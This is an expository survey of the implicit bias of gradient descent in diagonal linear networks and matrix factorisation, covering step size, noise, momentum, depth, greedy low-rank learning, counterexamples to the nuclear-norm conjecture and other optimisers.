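The step size changes where gradient descent ends in a diagonal network, though not in a plain linear model. For wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², a step of size η multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ. The step therefore multiplies uᵢvᵢ by 1 − 4η²gᵢ². Gradient flow keeps this product at its initial value α², but small finite steps shrink it whenever gᵢ is not zero.

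Even and colleagues prove that if gradient descent converges to an exact fit, that fit minimises nearly the same potential as under gradient flow, but with the final size of uᵢvᵢ replacing α² for each weight. With reasonable step sizes, the remaining correction is negligible when the initialisation is small. The result holds for any sequence of step sizes and for random batches. They also prove convergence when the steps are small enough.

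A smaller effective α does not guarantee a sparser solution, because the products can shrink by different amounts. In the example with α = 0.1, half the squared error as the loss and η = 0.1, the first product falls to 84% of its starting value and the second to 47%. The second weight, the only nonzero one in the sparse solution (0, 0.5), is therefore penalised more heavily relative to the first. Training ends at (0.076, 0.462), further from the sparse solution than the end point of gradient flow, (0.067, 0.467).

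Even and colleagues trained a diagonal network on 20 examples with 30 features, three of which had nonzero true weights. Larger steps lowered the test error for stochastic gradient descent, which used one example at a time, but raised it for full-batch gradient descent.

Their explanation starts from the sum of squared gradients for each weight, which determines how much its product shrinks. With Gaussian inputs, the first full-batch gradient is large mainly for the weights that should be nonzero, so the potential ends up penalising those weights most. Gradients from single examples are about equally large for all weights, so the effective α falls evenly and the potential moves closer to the ordinary ℓ1 norm. This explanation relies on the first few steps largely determining the relative sizes of these sums, which was observed in experiments but not proved.

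The effect is strongest at the edge of stability, just below the largest step size at which training still converges. Full-batch gradient descent then oscillates, mainly in the weights that should be nonzero, and these weights drift towards zero.

### Gradient noise

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, isolate the effect of noise by adding random fluctuations to gradient flow. The noise has a variance proportional to the loss and acts only along directions in the span of the data, as it does in stochastic gradient descent. For small enough step sizes, they prove that with high probability the flow reaches the exact fit with the smallest Q_α for the reduced scales

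αᵢ · exp(−2ηcᵢ ∫L dt),

where cᵢ is the average square of feature i and L is a quarter of the mean squared error. The more slowly the loss falls, the larger the integral and the sparser the solution.

They checked this on 40 examples with 100 features and five nonzero true weights. They ran stochastic gradient descent from α = 0.01, computed the reduced scales, and used them as the starting values for full-batch gradient descent. The two runs reached nearly the same solution. Adding random noise to the targets keeps the effective loss higher for longer and so favours sparser solutions, but too much noise can slow training or stop it from converging.

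The noise biases training towards sparse solutions, which helps only if the true weights are sparse. Pesme and colleagues nevertheless describe its effect as a systematic benefit, though they expect it to make no difference in the kernel regime.

### Momentum

Momentum also affects diagonal networks in a way that it does not affect plain linear regression. Papazov, Pesme and Flammarion (2024), in *Leveraging Continuous Time to Understand Momentum When Training Diagonal Linear Networks*, approximate gradient descent with momentum by the flow

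λ d²θ/dt² + dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), with λ = η/(1 − β)²,

where β is the momentum parameter. To a good approximation in their experiments, the path depends on η and β only through λ. For example, η = 0.0025 with β = 0.95 and η = 0.01 with β = 0.9 both give λ = 1. They should follow the same path, the second twice as fast as the first.

In a two-layer diagonal network with wᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, gradient flow keeps |aᵢ² − bᵢ²| constant. This quantity plays the same role as the product uᵢvᵢ above. Momentum changes it during training, and its final value helps determine the solution. Papazov and colleagues prove that for suitably small λ, momentum leads to solutions that generalise better than those of gradient flow when the true weights are sparse. They prove a similar but weaker result for stochastic gradient descent with momentum. In their experiments, the benefit was clear only when the inputs had a nonzero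 mean.

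## How singular values grow: small starts, depth and rank-by-rank learning

No single potential describes matrix factorisation in general, but we can follow the singular values of the learned matrix during training. From a small start, gradient descent on the factors raises the largest singular values first and leaves the others near zero for a long time. If the model fits the data before the others grow, training ends at a nearly low-rank matrix. Using more than two factors strengthens this effect.

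### One equation for each singular value

The simplest case is a target matrix M whose entries are all observed. Only one matrix fits them all exactly, so the optimiser cannot change where training ends, but it can change the order in which the model learns the parts of M. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) starts from this case, which Gissin and others had studied earlier.

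Let M be positive semidefinite, so that its eigenvalues are also its singular values, and train X = UUᵀ on half the squared error. The gradient with respect to X is G = X − M, and the factorised flow dX/dt = −GX − XG becomes

dX/dt = (M − X)X + X(M − X).

If training starts at X = αI, then X keeps the eigenvectors of M throughout. Each singular value σ of X follows its own equation,

dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ),

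where μ is the matching singular value of M. The solution is an S-curve:

σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt)).

While the singular value σ is small, it grows like e^(2μt), and it later levels off at its target μ. It reaches half its target at time ln(μ/α − 1)/(2μ), which is roughly ln(1/α)/(2μ) when α is tiny. For α = 0.0001, the exact time is 4.6 for μ = 1 and 34.5 for μ = 0.1.

| Time | Singular value with target 1 | Singular value with target 0.1 |
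|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.00025 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 34.5 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.099 |

Between times 10 and 20, X is close to a rank-one matrix, although M has rank 2. Gradient flow on X itself, starting from zero, has no such phase because every singular value follows σ(t) = μ(1 − e^(−t)) and reaches half its target at time 0.69.

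A smaller α delays a singular value's rise without slowing it. The climb from 10% to 90% of the target takes about 2.2/μ for any small α. With α = 10⁻⁸, the two singular values reach half their targets at times 9.2 and 80.6, so the gap between them grows from 30 to 71.

### Balanced factors and the growth law

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) derive a law for how the singular values of a product of N factors, W = W_N ⋯ W₁, grow in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. The law applies to matrix completion and matrix sensing as well as to fully observed targets.

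They assume that the factors are balanced at the start, which means that

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ = WⱼWⱼᵀ

for every pair of neighbouring factors. Gradient flow never changes the difference between the two sides, so balanced factors stay balanced. In a two-layer diagonal network, this is the rule that aᵢ² − bᵢ² stays constant. Factors that all start at the same multiple of the identity are exactly balanced. Small random factors are approximately balanced, because both sides of the equation are tiny.

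Balanced factors share the same singular values, and their singular vectors line up. Each singular value σ of W is therefore a product of N equal numbers s = σ^(1/N), one from each factor. Let u and v be the singular vectors of W that belong to σ, and let g = ⟨∇L(W), uvᵀ⟩ be the rate at which the loss changes with σ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to one of these numbers is g times the product of the others, so ds/dt = −s^(N−1)g. Since σ = s^N, it follows that

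dσ/dt = N·s^(N−1)·ds/dt = −N·σ^(2−2/N)·g.

The singular vectors can rotate during training, but this adds no term to the equation, because a vector of fixed length can only change at right angles to itself.

With one factor, the rate does not depend on σ. With two, it is proportional to σ, which gives the S-curve above. Adding more factors raises the exponent of σ and widens the gap between large and small singular values. The table compares the growth of two singular values, 1 and 0.01, when g is the same for both.

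| Number of factors | Exponent of σ | How many times faster the larger one grows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 4/3 | 464 |
| 4 | 3/2 | 1,000 |
| Tending to infinity | 2 | 10,000 |

The law alone does not determine the path, because g depends on the singular vectors. Arora and colleagues also derive equations for how these vectors rotate, and prove that the vectors can stop rotating only when they are aligned with the singular vectors of the loss gradient. In their experiments, the vectors were approximately aligned as long as the singular values kept changing.

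### Why deeper models tolerate a larger start

The single measurement A = diag(2, 1) with target 1 shows what the exponent does to the end point. Let the product W start at αI, so that each factor starts at α^(1/N) times the identity. The measurement pulls twice as hard on the first diagonal entry, σ₁, as on the second, σ₂. Dividing one growth equation by the other removes time from the problem. For two factors this gives σ₂² = ασ₁, as before. For three or more, with p = 1 − 2/N, it gives

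σ₂^(−p) = ½α^(−p) + ½σ₁^(−p).

The last term is positive however large σ₁ becomes, so σ₂ can never exceed 2^(1/p)·α. This limit is 8α for three factors and 4α for four. With two factors there is no such limit. The exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm is diag(0.5, 0), so the final value of σ₂ measures how far training is from it:

| Number of factors | Final σ₂, α = 0.01 | Final σ₂, α = 0.0001 |
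|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.0070 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.00067 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.00039 |

Making the start 100 times smaller reduces σ₂ about tenfold with two factors, 57-fold with three and 79-fold with four.

As α tends to zero, all the models with at least two factors approach the same solution. Arora and colleagues prove a general version of this for commuting measurements and factors that start at a multiple of the identity. At any depth of two or more, if the limit exists and fits the data, it has the smallest nuclear norm of any solution that does. Depth still changes how small the start has to be in this setting.

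Deeper models take longer to move away from zero. In the fully visible example with α = 0.0001, a model with three factors reaches the halfway points at times 20.7 and 197, compared with 4.6 and 34.5 for a model with two. The wait grows like ln(1/α) with two factors but like a power of 1/α with more (α^(−1/3) for three and α^(−1/2) for four).

### Depth in matrix completion

Arora and colleagues tested the effect of depth on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, with a random subset of the entries visible. All factors were 100 × 100, so the model did not limit the rank. They trained the factors by full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.001, starting from random entries with a standard deviation of 0.001.

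Models with three and four factors reconstructed the matrix much more accurately than models with two when few entries were visible, but all depths did well when many were. The same pattern appeared when random Gaussian measurements replaced the visible entries.

The size of the initial values mattered mainly when the factorisation had two factors. Dividing their standard deviation by 2 and by 4 pushed the two-factor solutions further towards low rank, but had no visible effect with three or four factors. Arora and colleagues suggest that two factors might eventually match three, but only with initial values far smaller than those common in deep learning.

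They also recorded the singular values during training on a rank-5 matrix with 2,000 visible entries and on 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens set. On both, small singular values moved more slowly and large ones faster as the number of factors increased, and the solutions had a lower effective rank. These runs started from small random factors, so the growth law described them well even though the factors were only approximately balanced.

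### Greedy low-rank learning

With missing entries, training does not know the right singular vectors in advance. Li and colleagues describe the path of gradient flow on X = UUᵀ by comparing it with an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning, which adds one column to U at a time:

1. Begin with X = 0 and no columns.
2. Compute −G, the negative gradient of the loss with respect to X, and its top eigenvector.
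3. Give U a new column, a tiny multiple of that eigenvector.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns until it settles at a stationary point, where the gradient with respect to U is zero.
5. If −G has no positive eigenvalue there, stop, because X then minimises the loss among all positive semidefinite matrices. Otherwise return to step 2.

When the target diag(1, 0.1) is fully visible, −G at zero is diag(1, 0.1). The first column therefore points along (1, 0), and the first phase ends at diag(1, 0). At that point, −G is diag(0, 0.1), so the second column points along (0, 1), and the second phase ends at the target.

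Gradient flow follows a similar path even though U has all its columns from the start. Near zero, G hardly changes, so the flow is approximately dU/dt = QU, where Q is the value of −G at zero. The solution is e^(tQ)U(0), in which the part of U(0) along each eigenvector of Q is multiplied by e^(μt), where μ is the eigenvalue. This is a continuous form of power iteration, a standard way to compute a top eigenvector. After a while the top eigenvector's direction dominates, and X is nearly rank one.

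X then grows until it comes close to a rank-one stationary point. There, the loss gradient no longer moves the large component, but the tiny components can still grow if −G has a positive eigenvalue. The component along the new top eigenvector grows fastest and moves X towards a rank-two stationary point. The smaller the initialisation, the longer the flow stays near each of these points.

Each phase of greedy low-rank learning retrains all of U, so earlier components can still change. An older method, rank-one matrix pursuit, adds the same kind of component but then adjusts only the components' weights. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, with a quarter of the entries visible on average. Greedy low-rank learning recovered the matrix fully, while rank-one matrix pursuit had difficulty doing so.

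### Which phases have proofs

Li and colleagues prove the equivalence for the first phase. They assume that the largest eigenvalue of Q, μ₁, is positive and larger than the next one, μ₂, and that the initialisation keeps a fixed share of its size along the top eigenvector as it shrinks. Then, after a shift in time, gradient flow from every such initialisation converges to the same path, which has rank at most one and is the path of the greedy algorithm.

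Suppose this path is bounded and leads to a rank-one matrix that minimises the loss. If the loss is also analytic, as squared error is, the end point of training converges to that matrix as the initialisation shrinks towards zero. Li and colleagues use this result to construct a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture.

If the rank-one stationary point does not minimise the loss, it is a saddle, so the loss still falls in some direction from it. Gradient flow from a random start almost never ends there. Li and colleagues also prove that if the flow approaches such a point in a suitable way, it leaves along the top eigenvector of −G and follows the next phase of the greedy algorithm.

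To chain the phases together, they need three further assumptions:

- Each phase ends at a local minimum among matrices of the rank it allows, and does not get stuck at a saddle.
- The top eigenvalue of −G is unique at every stopping point.
- As the start shrinks, the flow reaches each stopping point with a share of its remaining distance along the next eigenvector that does not vanish.

They expect these assumptions to hold for typical problems but leave the proof to future work. For matrix sensing under restricted isometry, Jin and others proved in 2023 that gradient descent from a small start passes through solutions of increasing rank until it recovers the true matrix.

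Experiments by Li and colleagues support the general picture for matrix completion. They ran gradient descent on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with about 30% of its entries visible, using 20 random starts of each size. The paths came closer to the greedy path as the size of the starts shrank, and they passed near the same stationary points.

### How small the start must be for the greedy path

With two factors, the greedy path can require an extremely small start. While the top component grows from α to ordinary size, the second component grows from α to roughly α^(1−μ₂/μ₁). In the completion problem above, μ₁ was 6.23 and μ₂ was 5.41, so the exponent is 0.13. Making the start 1,000 times smaller shrinks the unwanted second component by a factor of only 2.5.

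With three or more factors, the growth law gives a second component of about

α · (1 − μ₂/μ₁)^(−N/(N−2))

at the end of the first rise. This is proportional to α, so a start 1,000 times smaller makes the component 1,000 times smaller. But the constant can be large when the two eigenvalues are close. For 6.23 and 5.41, it is about 440 with three factors and 58 with four.

Li and colleagues prove that the error in the first phase is proportional to α if the factors start at a multiple of the identity, a rank-one matrix can fit the data, and further technical conditions hold. They conjecture the same for later phases. In their matrix completion experiments, deeper models found solutions close to the true low-rank matrix from a starting scale of about 0.001, whereas models with two factors needed a much smaller one.

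Adding more factors eventually brings little further benefit. Li and colleagues prove that the path converges to a fixed limit as the number of factors, N, grows, if time is rescaled to compensate for the faster training. In their simulations, the paths for one, two and four factors differed clearly, but those for 16 or more were almost the same.

### Low-rank phases under noise

Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, return to fully observed targets and ask whether the low-rank phases persist when the target is noisy. They analyse gradient descent with finite steps and use effective rank, defined here as the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm.

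Without noise, they look for a range of steps during which the effective rank of W stays close to that of the best rank-L approximation of the target. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the target's eigenvalues. For two factors that both start at αI, so that the product starts at α²I, this range ends at step

[ln(λ_{L+1}/α² − 1) − ln(1/ε′ − 1)] / (2ηλ_{L+1}).

This is the time at which the S-curve for the next eigenvalue reaches a chosen small fraction ε′ of its target, divided by the step size η. Wang and Chou prove that the range exists if λ_L > λ_{L+1}, the leading eigenvalues are far enough apart, and α and η are small enough.

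In their example, the eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 1, each factor starts at 0.01 times the identity, and the step size is 0.005. The effective rank has three clear plateaus, corresponding to the rank-1, rank-2 and rank-3 approximations. The S-curve formula gives halfway points at about 115, 216 and 921 steps.

Suppose the visible target is the true matrix plus a symmetric noise matrix E. The noise moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖, the spectral norm of E. Wang and Chou prove that during the low-rank phase of the noisy problem, the effective rank of W differs from that of the true rank-L approximation by at most 2L‖E‖/λ₁, plus an approximation error that stays small if the initialisation is small enough.

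If the true matrix has eigenvalues 10 and 5, with the rest zero, and ‖E‖ is 0.5, the first term is 0.2, compared with a true effective rank of 1.5. When the product starts at 0.0001 times the identity, the two large eigenvalues pass their halfway points by about time 1.2. A noise eigenvalue of 0.5 does not reach its halfway point until time 8.5, and at time 4 it is only 0.005. Stopping at time 4 gives a matrix very close to rank two, although noise still affects its two large eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.

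Training for longer removes this advantage, because gradient descent eventually fits the noisy target, apart from its negative eigenvalues. One theorem in the paper states that training converges to the noiseless target, but its error bound keeps a term proportional to ‖E‖. Wang and Chou also bound how far noise can shift the start and end of the low-rank phase, but only if λ_{L+1} exceeds ‖E‖ by more than α². This condition excludes a true matrix of rank exactly L, such as that in the example above.

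## Where the nuclear-norm conjecture fails: rank against norm

The 2017 conjecture that gradient descent on two factors, started near zero, reaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm is false. Training that raises one singular value at a time favours low rank, and a low-rank matrix can have a large nuclear norm. In many matrix completion problems, low rank describes the outcome better than minimal nuclear norm does, though there are exceptions.

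### First doubts from deeper models

Arora and colleagues extended the proof of the conjecture for commuting measurements to every depth of two or more. But in their matrix completion experiments, the solution changed with depth, which nuclear-norm minimisation alone cannot explain.

A norm that depends on depth might explain which solution training reaches. Penalising the squared size of all N factors amounts to penalising the sum of σ^(2/N) over the singular values σ of the product. Up to a power, this is a Schatten quasi-norm, (Σσ^p)^(1/p) with p below 1. A quasi-norm satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a constant factor. A smaller p favours low rank more strongly. But Arora and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that for some commuting measurements, the solution training reaches is not even a local minimum of any Schatten quasi-norm with p below 1.

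This can happen with a single measurement. If the measurement matrix is the 2 × 2 identity and the target is 1, an exact fit needs a trace of 1. If all factors start at the same multiple of the identity, their product stays a multiple of the identity and ends at diag(0.5, 0.5), whatever the depth. This matrix has a nuclear norm of 1, the smallest possible for an exact fit. For p = ½, its quasi-norm is 2, while that of diag(1, 0) is 1. Even a small move towards diag(1, 0) lowers the quasi-norm.

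Arora and colleagues used the effective rank to compare solutions whose small singular values are never exactly zero. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives values ρᵢ that can be treated as probabilities, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σρᵢ ln ρᵢ). Singular values of 4 and 3 give an effective rank of 1.98, and 5 and 0 give exactly 1.

When few entries were observed, the factorised models reached solutions with lower effective rank but higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. The effect was stronger for deeper models. Arora and colleagues conjectured that no norm or quasi-norm can describe the outcome on every set of observed entries.

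### A completion problem that drives every norm to infinity

Razin and Cohen (2020) proved this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* with a 2 × 2 matrix. The two off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry x is missing.

Every exact fit has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1, so none has rank one. The product of the two singular values is the absolute value of the determinant, which is 1, so the smaller can approach zero only if the larger grows without bound. This requires x to go to plus or minus infinity.

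| Missing entry x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.618 and 0.618 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.099 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.010 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

The nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms are all smallest at x = 0, where the effective rank is largest. Any other norm or quasi-norm also grows without bound as |x| does, so minimising it keeps x bounded.

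Gradient flow can do the opposite. If the factors start balanced and their product W has a positive determinant, the growth law for singular values implies that none of them can reach zero in finite time. The determinant therefore stays positive, so W₁₁W₂₂ > W₁₂W₂₁ throughout training. As the model fits the data, the right-hand side tends to 1 and W₂₂ tends to 0, which forces the missing entry, W₁₁, towards infinity. When the loss, half the sum of squared errors, has fallen to 0.0001, W₁₁ is already at least 68 in absolute value. Meanwhile, the effective rank falls towards 1.

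The determinant of a square matrix with independent random entries, each drawn from a continuous distribution symmetric about zero, is positive with probability exactly one half, because flipping the sign of one row reverses the sign of the determinant but leaves the distribution unchanged. The same holds for a product of such matrices. Scaling down the initial matrix does not change the sign of its determinant, so a smaller initialisation cannot prevent the divergence. If the determinant starts negative, it already has the same sign as the determinants of the exact fits, and the argument does not imply that x diverges.

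The theorem covers every depth of two or more, but it assumes that the loss tends to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that it does for two factors whose product starts at αI with α at most 1. For other cases they rely on experiments, in which the missing entry grew as the loss fell. The effect was much stronger with three factors than with two.

The counterexample also works when the bottom-right entry is nonzero. If that entry is 0.01, setting x = 100 gives a rank-one completion. When training starts from a matrix with a positive determinant, an exact fit in the limit requires 0.01x ≥ 1. The nuclear norm of the fitted matrix is then at least 100.01, while the smallest possible for a completion is 2.

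Still, this does not refute the conjecture as Gunasekar and colleagues stated it, because they assumed that training has a finite limit and considered only positive semidefinite matrices. No positive semidefinite matrix has a 0 on the diagonal and a 1 beside it. If the 0 is replaced by 0.01, the rank-one completion has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite completions, as the conjecture predicts.

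### A counterexample in the original setting

Li, Luo and Lyu supplied a positive semidefinite counterexample in their paper on greedy low-rank learning. It is a 4 × 4 symmetric matrix in which only the entries 1 and 100 below are visible:

| | Visible entries | Rank-two solution | Rank-one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ?, ?, 1, 100 | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 1, 100, 1, 100 |
| Row 2 | ?, ?, 100, ? | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 100, 10,000, 100, 10,000 |
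| Row 3 | 1, 100, ?, ? | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 1, 100, 1, 100 |
| Row 4 | 100, ?, ?, ? | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 100, 10,000, 100, 10,000 |
| Nuclear norm | | 400 | 20,002 |

The nuclear norm here is the trace. The visible 100 in row 1 requires X₁₁X₄₄ ≥ 100², so X₁₁ + X₄₄ is at least 200. The visible 100 in row 2 requires the same of X₂₂ + X₃₃. No solution can therefore have a nuclear norm below 400, and the rank-two solution attains it. The rank-one solution is vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), and its diagonal adds up to 20,002. (The paper's text puts the wrong label on this second norm, but the value is correct.)

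As the initialisation shrinks towards zero, gradient flow on X = UUᵀ approaches the rank-one solution. At X = 0, the negative gradient equals the visible entries and is zero elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is 100.5, with an eigenvector close to (1, 1, 1, 1), so the first phase of greedy learning follows a vector of the form (p, q, p, q). This vector soon fits the entries equal to 100, with p and q both near 10. But p² is then also near 100, while the visible entry it should match is 1, so p falls to 1 and q rises to 100. The only stationary points along this path, other than zero, are exact fits. Since a rank-one matrix fits the data, the greedy path ends at rank one, and the theorem on the first phase applies. The limit therefore exists and fits the data exactly, but its nuclear norm is 50 times the smallest possible, so the conjecture is false.

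However, this would not be visible in any practical run with the value 100. The second eigenvalue is 99.5, so with two factors the unwanted component shrinks only like α^0.01, and making it ten times smaller requires an initial α about 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller. If training starts from αI with α = 0.0001, the second component is still more than 80% as large as the first when the model fits the large entries. Training then ends close to the rank-two solution, with a nuclear norm near 400.

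Replacing 100 by 2 makes the contrast smaller but lets it appear without such a small start. The nuclear norms are then 8 and 10, the eigenvalues are 2.56 and 1.56, and the unwanted component shrinks like α^0.39 during the first rise. Both the conjecture and its refutation concern the limit of infinitely small starts. At ordinary starting sizes, the nuclear norm can still describe the solution better than rank does for some data.

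### Why the early tests supported the conjecture

With enough data, minimising rank and minimising the nuclear norm select the same matrix. *Global Convergence Analysis of Vanilla Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Matrix Completion* (2025) credits Candès and Recht with proving that minimising the nuclear norm recovers a low-rank matrix exactly if the visible entries are a large enough uniform sample and the matrix is incoherent, meaning that its singular vectors are spread over many rows and columns. The same paper cites a proof by Ma and Fattahi that gradient descent from a small start also converges globally in positive semidefinite completion, even when U has more columns than the true rank requires. As under restricted isometry, one cannot tell from such data whether gradient descent was lowering the rank or the nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues explained the earlier results this way,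 and their own experiments distinguished the two criteria only when they hid more entries.

*Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) adds that the restriction to positive semidefinite matrices often leaves a low-rank matrix as the only exact fit, so any optimiser that fits the measurements exactly must reach it. This objection does not cover all of the 2017 evidence, because projected descent on X fitted the same measurements with a different positive semidefinite matrix. The exhaustive search from 2017 stopped at 3 × 3 matrices, so it could not have found the counterexample, which is a 4 × 4 matrix.

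### Which entries are visible

The pattern of visible entries can determine which description fits. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, draw a graph with one node for each row and each column, and an edge for each visible entry. The data are connected if this graph is in one piece, ignoring rows and columns with no visible entries, so that any visible entry can be reached from any other through shared rows and columns.

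They trained X = AB, with two separate full-size factors, on three matrices that differ by one visible entry each:

| Visible entries, row by row | Pattern | Smallest nuclear norm? | Smallest rank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Disconnected | No | No |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Disconnected, complete blocks | Yes | No |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | Connected | No | Yes |

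In the first two patterns, the 5 shares no row or column with the other entries. The gradient for the 5 changes only the third row of A and the third column of B, and the other gradients change neither. Training therefore solves two separate problems. A solution of the lowest overall rank would require their singular vectors to align, but nothing in training aligns them.

Within a connected piece, training still favours low rank. In the first pattern, the piece containing 1, 2 and 3 has one gap. Filling it with 6 makes the piece rank one, with a nuclear norm of 7.07, while filling it with 1 would lower the nuclear norm to 5. In the second pattern, the 4 is visible and the piece has no gaps, so there is no longer a choice between lower rank and lower nuclear norm within it.

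Bai and colleagues prove that if every separate piece is complete in this way, a limit that fits the data has the smallest nuclear norm. This holds even for patterns whose measurements do not commute, such as the second one above.

The result for connected data has less theoretical support. In experiments on every visibility pattern of a 3 × 3 matrix, training found the lowest rank for the connected patterns and missed it for the disconnected ones. The accompanying theorem assumes most of what needs to be proved, namely that training reaches an optimum at each rank before moving to the next. Shin and Yun (2026) prove one small case in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*. If the two entries in the first column of a 2 × 2 matrix are visible and training fits them, the rows of A end up nearly parallel to the first column of B. The squared relative error is at most proportional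 to ‖A(0)‖²_F, so a small initialisation gives a nearly rank-one matrix.

Both refutations fit this picture. The three visible entries in Razin and Cohen's example are connected. In the 4 × 4 example, the visible entries in rows 1 and 2 share no columns with those in rows 3 and 4, so the problem would be disconnected if X were a product of two separate factors. But with X = UUᵀ, row i and column i use the same parameters, which joins the visible entries into one chain, 4–1–3–2.

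### How exact the rank description is

Gradient descent can't be expected to minimise rank in every case either, because finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear constraints is computationally hard in the worst case. Razin and Cohen therefore describe gradient descent as a local search for low rank. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, extends the idea to tensor factorisations, which learn arrays with more than two indices.

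Any nonzero initialisation also leaves small singular values in the solution. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) reports matrix-completion experiments with a true matrix of rank 3 and full-size factors. Ordinary factorisation found only approximately low-rank solutions, whose singular values fell off faster when the initialisation was closer to zero. A modified model, UDU, reached exactly rank 3 from every initialisation size tested. *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing* (2020) finds that a high-rank initialisation far from zero generally removes the bias towards the true low-rank matrix.

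With disconnected data and two factors, even an infinitely small start can leave the rank high. Shin and Yun solve the case in which square blocks along the diagonal are visible and all visible entries equal the same positive number. Take a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and both other entries missing. The all-ones matrix is a rank-one solution. Suppose every factor starts with α on the diagonal and α/2 elsewhere. Their formulas give these singular values at the end of training:

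| Number of factors | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 and 0.00035 | 2.0 and 0.0000004 |

With two factors, each visible entry depends only on its own row of one factor and its own column of the other. Both singular values grow in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at its initial value of 9 to 1 for every α. With three factors, both visible entries depend on the whole middle matrix. Shin and Yun call such dynamics coupled and prove that, under these dynamics, the solution approaches rank one as α shrinks for their family of initialisations.

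Starting all factors at a multiple of the identity is an exception at every depth. The off-diagonal entries stay at zero, and training ends at the identity matrix, whose singular values are both 1. Random starts from a continuous distribution avoid this with probability one when there are at least three factors. The convergence proof does not cover random starts, but experiments with Gaussian starts showed the same trend.

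Earlier training can also keep the rank high, even if the data later become connected. Suppose a two-factor model starts at a multiple of the identity and first trains on two diagonal entries, both equal to 1, until it reaches the identity matrix. Training then continues with a third observed entry, 0.1 at the top right. The rank-one completion has 10 at the bottom left, but Shin and Yun prove that continued training makes that entry negative. They also bound the stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. In this example it stays above 1.44, whereas a rank-one matrix has a stable rank of 1. The factors are already large, so a small change fits the new entry, and training stops before it removes the rank-two structure learned earlier.

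Larger experiments showed the same problem. Shin and Yun trained models on 2,000 entries of a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5, then added 1,000 more entries and continued training. The earlier training harmed two-factor models most. It did little harm to deeper models, which had already found solutions of lower rank in the first phase. Kleinman and others had reported in 2024 that depth makes the problem worse, but they trained for a fixed number of steps, whereas Shin and Yun continued until the loss fell below a threshold. Slower convergence in deeper models may therefore explain the disagreement.

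## Other optimisers on matrix factorisation

Gradient descent on a product of factors favours low-rank solutions because small singular values grow much more slowly than large ones. Muon and sign descent remove most of this difference. Adam, Shampoo and K-FAC can remove it too, but a small constant in each of their updates restores the slow growth when gradients or singular values are small enough. These results concern the order in which singular values grow. There is much less evidence about which matrix training selects when many fit the data.

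### One equation for all the methods

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, compare six optimisers on a product of N factors when the whole target matrix is visible. They make three assumptions:

- The factors are balanced at the start.
- The factors' singular vectors line up with each other and with those of the target.
- The optimiser treats all factors alike and preserves this alignment.

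Each singular value σ of the product then equals s^N, where s is the matching singular value of every factor. If the target value is μ, the gradient with respect to s in one factor is g = (σ − μ)s^(N−1). An optimiser turns g into an update z and changes s at the rate −z, so by the chain rule

dσ/dt = −N·σ^(1−1/N)·z.

The term σ^(1−1/N) comes from the factorisation, so it is the same for every optimiser. For gradient descent, z = g, which gives the growth law with exponent 2 − 2/N.

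Some methods need stronger assumptions than others. Gradient flow keeps balanced factors balanced whether or not they are aligned, but most other optimisers do so only when the factors are aligned. Sign descent and Adam act on individual entries, so for them the factors have to be diagonal matrices. Rotating the target changes how these two methods behave, whereas gradient descent and Muon behave the same way in any rotated basis.

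### Muon and sign descent

Ideal Muon replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient by 1, and sign descent does the same to the entries of a diagonal gradient. Both therefore have z = 1 or z = −1, and

dσ/dt = N·σ^(1−1/N)·sign(μ − σ).

So s moves towards μ^(1/N) at speed 1. A singular value that starts at α reaches half its target, μ/2, at time (μ/2)^(1/N) − α^(1/N).

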